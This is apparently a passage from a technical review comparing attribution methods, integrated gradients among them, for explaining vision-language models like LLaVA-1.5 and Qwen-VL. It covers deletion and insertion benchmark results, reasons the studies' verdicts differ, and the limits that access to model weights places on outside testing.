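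Two other comparisons on vision-language models leave out integrated gradients. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare seven existing methods with their own in *Tracing the Evidence*, and none of the seven is integrated gradients. Xing and colleagues include a relative of it, iterated integrated attributions (IIA), which integrates over gradients and attention maps in several layers. On MMStar, where their areas run from 0 for the blurred image to 1 for the intact one, they found:

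| Method | LLaVA-1.5, deletion (lower is better) | LLaVA-1.5, insertion (higher is better) | LLaVA-OneVision, deletion | LLaVA-OneVision, insertion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Their own mask search | 0.292 | 0.953 | 0.317 | 0.870 |
| IIA | 0.333 | 0.870 | 0.621 | 0.578 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.689 | 0.372 | 0.406 | 0.550 |
| T-MM (attention with gradients) | 0.869 | 0.283 | 0.575 | 0.620 |

IIA came a close second in LLaVA-1.5 and had the worst deletion area in LLaVA-OneVision. The winning method searches for a mask that does well on deletion and insertion, so it had an advantage on this test. IIA's result in LLaVA-1.5 suggests that integrating gradients can work well for that model, but IIA differs too much from integrated gradients for its results to show how well integrated gradients would do.

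### Why the verdicts differ

The results conflict most clearly for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the object-token experiments of Neo and Schaumlöffel, removing the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest did far more damage than removing random ones, yet Ky and colleagues found its image scores no better than random. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Neo and colleagues used 50 steps rather than 5, and both object studies used only photographs where the model failed once the object was gone. Both also replaced tokens after the encoder, whereas Ky and colleagues blurred patches before it, which may leave enough colour and shape for the model to guess. A deletion area also depends on the whole ranking, so it can fail to reflect a good choice of the first 40 tokens.

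The target output also matters. When Ky and colleagues explained a single answer token on MMStar, rollout ranked image patches better than AttnLRP in both LLaVA-1.5 (0.150 against 0.020 for insertion minus deletion) and InternVL (0.212 against 0.068). On the same benchmark, Yuan and colleagues explained Qwen3-VL-8B's whole responses, including the reasoning before the answer, and AttnLRP did better than rollout on both insertion (0.563 against 0.539) and deletion (0.384 against 0.439). The models also differed, so the target may not be the only cause, but neither study supports a general claim that one method is better.

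Results for image classifiers support the same conclusion. Nishankar and colleagues tested their 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers. In most networks, Grad-CAM and a variant of it scored best at hitting a box around the object, but stricter tests with pixel-level outlines showed that much of this advantage came from the boxes being easy to hit. The methods scored almost the same on one common measure of faithfulness. Picard and colleagues also found that changing the replacement value could change which method ranked first.

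A comparison of integrated gradients with other methods is most informative when it uses the same model, task and target output as the heatmap being assessed, and enough steps for the scores to converge. None of the comparisons on vision-language models described here reports a completeness gap, so it is hard to know how much of the poor performance is due to the method and how much to the approximation.

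### Access to the model

Integrated gradients requires access to the model's gradients, and therefore its weights, which Nguyen and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. A company can run it on its own models, but outsiders can run it only on open-weight models such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL. Ky and colleagues left proprietary models out of their comparison because the companies' interfaces don't provide logits.

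Like integrated gradients, most of the alternatives need access to the model's internals. AttnLRP and Grad-CAM need a backward pass through the model, and rollout needs its attention weights. Occlusion needs only the output, so someone without that access can cover part of a picture, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. If the service doesn't return probabilities, they will miss any effect too small to change the answer. Outsiders also can't remove image tokens after the encoder, so they can test which parts of the picture matter but not which tokens.

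Limited access to a model is a bigger obstacle than its size. Nguyen and colleagues applied their method to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, where steering raised the share of preferred responses from 73.6% to 76.2%. But the direct comparisons of attribution methods on vision-language models used much smaller models, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the ranking of the methods varies even among those models.
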